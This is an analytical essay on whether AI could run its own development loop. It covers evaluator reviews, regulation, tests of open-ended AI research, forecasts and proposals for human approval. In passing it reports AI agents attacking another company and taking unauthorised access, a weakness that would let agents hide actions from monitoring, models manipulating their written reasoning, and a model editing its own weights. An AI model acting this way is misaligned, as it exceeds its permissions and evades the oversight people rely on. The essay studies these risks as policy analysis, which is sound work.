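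OpenAI's behaviour in August is some evidence that a developer can pause alone despite competition. Axios called the slowing of Astra possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to holding back one of its own models over cyber concerns, and OpenAI did so with rivals close behind. However, it had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, and it resumed its largest run within six weeks. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would accept a longer delay over a risk that had not yet caused an incident.

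Delaying a release may also hurt developers' business less than they fear. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues that who has the best model is "the wrong question", because OpenAI's advantage lies in the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. If she is right, a company with loyal users can hold back a model for a month without losing many of them. That helps OpenAI more than a smaller developer. It also does less to relieve the pressure on research, since researchers may want to use a model immediately even if customers can wait for it.

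### Whether the evidence supports the decision

A company under this kind of pressure can also reach its conclusion before it has the evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it.

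The weak staff survey described earlier was part of the problem. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed the danger of AI fully automating research, but not the danger of a large acceleration while people were still doing part of the work, which could also be serious.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. The decision may well have been right, but people outside the company could justify it only in hindsight, which is a poor basis for approving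 a riskier model.

Anthropic had given METR additional non-public material for the review. METR expected the company to revise the public report and published a second review covering the expected changes. That is a useful response to criticism, though it came three months after the original report.

In its review of Anthropic's August report, described earlier, METR likewise agreed that the risk was low but objected to the public case for that conclusion. Without METR's access to confidential material, readers would have had only the weaker public argument.

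### What outsiders can compel

METR can criticise a risk report but can't stop a release. Governments have more power, but mostly over what companies publish or sell. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have laws requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 also applies to some internal deployment. Large developers must cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July attack. The law does not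 let the state order a company to stop using a model.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. But the act's duties mainly apply to models that companies place on that market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. For AI development, the most important question is whether this exclusion covers using a model to build the next commercial one, and the wording does not settle it.

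American federal law offers no equivalent power. OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily when it delayed Astra in August, an official told Axios. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue. Its proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It lists automated research among the risks and would require companies to secure their whole development environment, but the blocking power it describes applies to deployment, so it might not cover a model that did dangerous work while being used only inside the company.

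James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports. If the court agreed, the limit would apply before a model existed, much earlier than any of the release rules, though it would still require a competent overseer.

Evaluators who work inside the companies are the most likely candidates. They already see more internal deployment than most regulators do, since METR's October study of Anthropic included unreleased models. They have no authority to stop anything, and the company decides what they may see and publish. Their power comes from being able to tell the public or a board that the company's account is wrong.

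A pilot review at OpenAI shows the value and limits of this access. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

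## What would have to change for AI to run the whole loop

Evaluators inside the companies report on a development process that people still direct. For AI to run the whole loop, it would have to be able to do all the work, and a company would have to let it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable when AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without help and at the same cost. Even then, a company might still employ researchers because it adopts the technology slowly or because regulation requires them.

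Conversely, a company in a close race could hand decisions to a system that makes them badly. Agents can also take access that nobody has given them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

To run the whole loop, AI would have to be able to choose worthwhile problems, work reliably for weeks and judge results without a person checking them. People would also have to give it standing access to compute and money, and the power to scale up and release models.

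### Choosing worthwhile problems

Models are getting better at designing experiments, but there is little evidence that they can choose good problems, partly because few people have tried to measure this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. They arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or for strategy, and they warn that evidence of progress at the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation.

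One proposal is to track how much compute a company gives to experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people. This would show how much managers trust AI's judgment about which experiments to run, though they might trust it too much. A company could get stronger evidence by letting AI set the agenda for half of its research teams, chosen at random, and giving every team the same compute. Random selection matters because managers would otherwise probably give AI the subjects where it was most likely to succeed. AI would pass this test if, after a year or so, the teams it led had contributed at least as many improvements to the company's models as the other teams.

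### A test of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give an agent a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

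One question was whether researchers could break down a language model's personas into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for renting chips, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People only fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

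The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did much worse at deciding what to do next. The one studying personas had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours when the first gave some positive results. The other tried six approaches to the detector and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it began a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

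AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think this may mean models are better at judging research than doing it. If so, developers could use a model's judgements as a reward in training. But both papers were poor, so the test cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

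Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same failures. That agent also spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

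Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI tried newer models on its own work in November, and none met its standard for employees, but *TasteVal* found that Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than human experts. Neither study repeated the test of whether a model could take an open question to a publishable paper.

How much these failures matter depends on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could produce much of it even if they still failed this test. But even incremental work requires noticing that an approach has failed and trying something else, which these agents did badly.

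### Weeks of reliable work

Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. The length of these tasks has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, agents could do tasks that take a 40-hour working week after about seven more months, and tasks that take three working months (480 hours) after about 21, near the end of 2027. Toner and colleagues expect that a high degree of automation would require reliable work on tasks that take people several months or longer.

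But these lengths describe tasks that a model completes only half the time. If a project required ten such tasks in a row and the agent had only one try at each, the agent would finish about one project in a thousand (0.5^10). To finish 90% of projects, it would need to succeed at about 99% of the tasks. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, so the poor backtracking that Kirgis and colleagues saw is a serious obstacle to long projects.

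A company could show that it had met this condition by giving agents a random sample of projects from its normal queue, each expected to take a person several weeks. The agents would have to succeed as often as staff, with nobody intervening, and the company would have to count every abandoned project. Even if agents completed 45 of 50 projects, their true success rate could be as low as about 79%.

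### Evaluation that holds without human checking

Long projects are useful only if someone or something can tell whether they worked. AI judges, automatic scorers and monitors already do much of this checking, but people still have to find the errors these tools make. One of the main ways to find them, reading models' written reasoning, is becoming less dependable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing limit on AI progress.

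A company would need people to do extensive checks before it could show that evaluation no longer needs them. For perhaps a year, experts could recheck a random sample of results without seeing the AI's verdict, and plant faults to see how many the AI caught. The AI would pass if serious errors were no more common in the work it had evaluated than in work evaluated by people. The test would also have to cover at least one change of model, since a judge that works well on today's models may fail on their successors.

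Small error rates matter more in a closed loop. If each model had a 2% chance of passing a serious, undetected flaw to its successor, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations would be about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Anthropic worries that rare misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

### Standing access and delegated power

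Agents already use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But agents don't control the compute they use. A researcher who starts an agent on her project can also stop it, and the agent can't decide to spend next month's budget on something else.

A group of agents would have standing access if its budget renewed without anyone approving it and the agents could move that budget between projects. Records of who can change the budget limits would show whether this had happened, but a large bill for AI use would not.

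Companies are further from delegating the power to scale and deploy. The safety frameworks described earlier give these decisions to executives or internal committees. A company could change this openly, with a policy that lets an AI system approve a training run, or less visibly, with a rule that a run goes ahead unless somebody objects within a day.

AI could also gain real authority over these decisions without any change in policy. A company could test for this by occasionally planting a serious flaw in a recommendation to its decision-makers, then cancelling the decision before it took effect. If they approved flawed recommendations as readily as sound ones, their approval would no longer be a meaningful check.

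### Partly closed loops

AI could run large parts of development long before it met all these conditions.

| Arrangement | What AI does alone | What people keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automated component | Improves one part of the process, such as training code | The rest of development | The other parts limit the gain |
| Automatic between checkpoints | Runs experiments until it reaches a set limit | The goal, the limit and a review at each checkpoint | Errors can build up between reviews |
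| Human veto | Takes each step unless someone objects | The power to stop it | Overloaded staff may not object in time |
| Human release decision | Chooses research, trains models and evaluates them | The decision to release a model | An unreleased model can build its successor |

AlphaEvolve already improves individual components. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of automation to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute. If AI reduced the compute for one of them to almost nothing, training would still need half the original compute, so its efficiency could at most double. Further progress would depend on the part that AI could not improve.

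The weak-to-strong project comes close to a loop that is automatic between checkpoints, since people chose the problem and the score and agents then worked for five days. If research became eight times faster, though, a weekly review would cover what used to be eight weeks of work. Limiting how much compute agents can use before the next review would adjust better to faster agents, but it would not account for experiments that come to need less compute.

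If people keep only the decision to release a model, they protect the public from bad models more than they control development. A company could truthfully say that people approve every release while its AI systems designed and trained a series of successors internally. To keep people in the development loop, the company would have to require their approval before each model started work on the next one.

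### Why the last human step becomes so costly

Amdahl's law also explains why companies will want to remove the remaining human steps, since the steps that don't speed up limit how fast the whole process can go. Suppose agents work 50 times as fast as people on the 100-hour project from earlier sections. If agents take over 90 hours of the work and people still do the other 10, the project takes 10 + 90/50 = 11.8 hours.

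| Share of work done by AI | Hours of human work | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 50 |

In the first case, the research lead's ten hours make up 85% of the project's time, so faster agents would save little more.

Reducing a person's work from ten hours to five increases the speed-up by 6, but removing the last five hours increases it by more than 35. The incentive to replace people therefore grows as fewer human steps remain. A company that kept those five hours would work at less than a third of the pace of a rival that removed them.

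The company has alternatives to removing her. If better tools let her make equally good decisions in half the time, the project would take 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 23 times. Agents could also work on other projects while waiting for her, which would keep the machines busy but wouldn't shorten this project.

Waiting for chips changes the calculation more. If 30 of the original 100 hours were spent running experiments that faster agents could not shorten, the project would take 36.3 hours with five hours of human work and 31.4 hours without any. Removing the research lead would save 13% of the time, compared with 71% when nothing else held the project up. OpenAI says compute already limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish. If it does, keeping people in the loop will slow companies down less than the table suggests.

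### Whether progress would feed on itself

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because models don't develop good judgement or because chips and energy run short, but today's AI still spreads through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, available compute determines the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the second future is the most likely on current evidence.

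Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that faster coding under human direction is not self-improvement. This is fair criticism of the looser uses of the term, and Anthropic agrees that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But who runs the loop is a separate question from how fast it goes, because progress could accelerate even while people direct the work.

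Cunningham and colleagues try to answer the second question. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of researchers or the compute used for training. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Full automation alone does not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find. The condition is

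return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to a proportional change in another. The estimated return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. With capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

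They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated in March, the gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This is below the threshold, and the staff's estimate is probably too high, which would make the actual gain even smaller.

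The calculation is rough because it combines Opus 4.8's score with what staff said about a different model, Mythos Preview, and treats staff productivity as if it were the productivity of research as a whole. It also averages over a period in which AI's contribution was probably rising. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff claimed in October would meet the threshold if their newer model scored no more than about 17 points above 3.7 Sonnet, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is strengthening, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

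Limited compute could weaken the feedback, because more ideas may require more experiments and some algorithmic improvements may only help very large models. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once a company has too little compute to use them. But more capable models can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Progress could also accelerate only on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics.

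Toner and colleagues explain why new evidence may not settle the disagreement. Some experts expect automation to compound, while others expect progress to plateau, a few tasks to keep holding it back, or research to keep needing new kinds of human work. When AI struggles with a task that seems simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, optimists can blame poor software and expect it to improve soon. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

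If researchers keep taking on new kinds of work after agents take over their old tasks, that would support the view that research will continue to need people. That view would look much weaker if their work shrinks to approvals and they take on nothing new.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AI might run its own development vary partly because they describe different events.

| Source and date | Forecast or goal | What would count |
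|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Goal for March 2028 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 2027, if the trend holds | AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks |
| Experts surveyed by METR, August 2025 | Median 20% chance by 2029 | Effective compute growing three times as fast |
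| Superforecasters surveyed by METR, August 2025 | Median 8% chance by 2029 | The same |

Cunningham and colleagues cite both Clark's forecast and METR's surveys. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a large enough increase in the chip supply could cause the acceleration METR asked about without AI running any research.

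Clark's forecast is about what AI could do, so it could come true at a company that still required people to approve every step. OpenAI's goal includes a human supervisor by definition, so meeting it in March 2028 would not necessarily mean that AI ran the whole loop. Kahn says the planned system could set its own research questions, which goes further than OpenAI's wording.

Clark works for a company that has good inside evidence, but it also has a commercial interest in people believing its technology is powerful. METR's respondents made their forecasts before most of the progress described here. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests the forecasts may have been too cautious, though METR was measuring something different.

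### Whether to close the loop

These forecasts do not settle whether a company should let AI run its own development. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It said the decision to proceed should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, and it wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. It is still working towards an automated researcher, partly because such a system could also do safety research.

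Pachocki argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. Pachocki also wants outside auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the companies' safety frameworks, which would become mandatory. But he thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It could still be right if the defences arrive before the models they are meant to stop, but nobody can guarantee that.

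A more direct proposal is to require a person's approval at particular steps. The researchers whose model edited its own weights in November want this for every model an AI makes. Such a rule would be relatively easy to write, and it would prevent a company from quietly dropping the last human step. But it would not ensure that the person understood what she was approving. A useful rule would also have to give her enough time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse. Those requirements would slow the company down, and the delay would matter more as agents got faster. Companies in countries without the rule would gain an advantage.

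Slowing development everywhere would avoid that problem, but rivals would have to trust each other or be able to check on each other. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had too. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War arms agreement, depended on decades of work to build trust and inspection methods.

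One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mainly change who is in the lead. This objection is weaker against a short pause for repairs, such as OpenAI's two-week pause after the July incident, than against a long one meant to give society time to prepare. It also supports what a leading developer would want to do anyway. Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same, but the systems needed to verify this do not yet exist.
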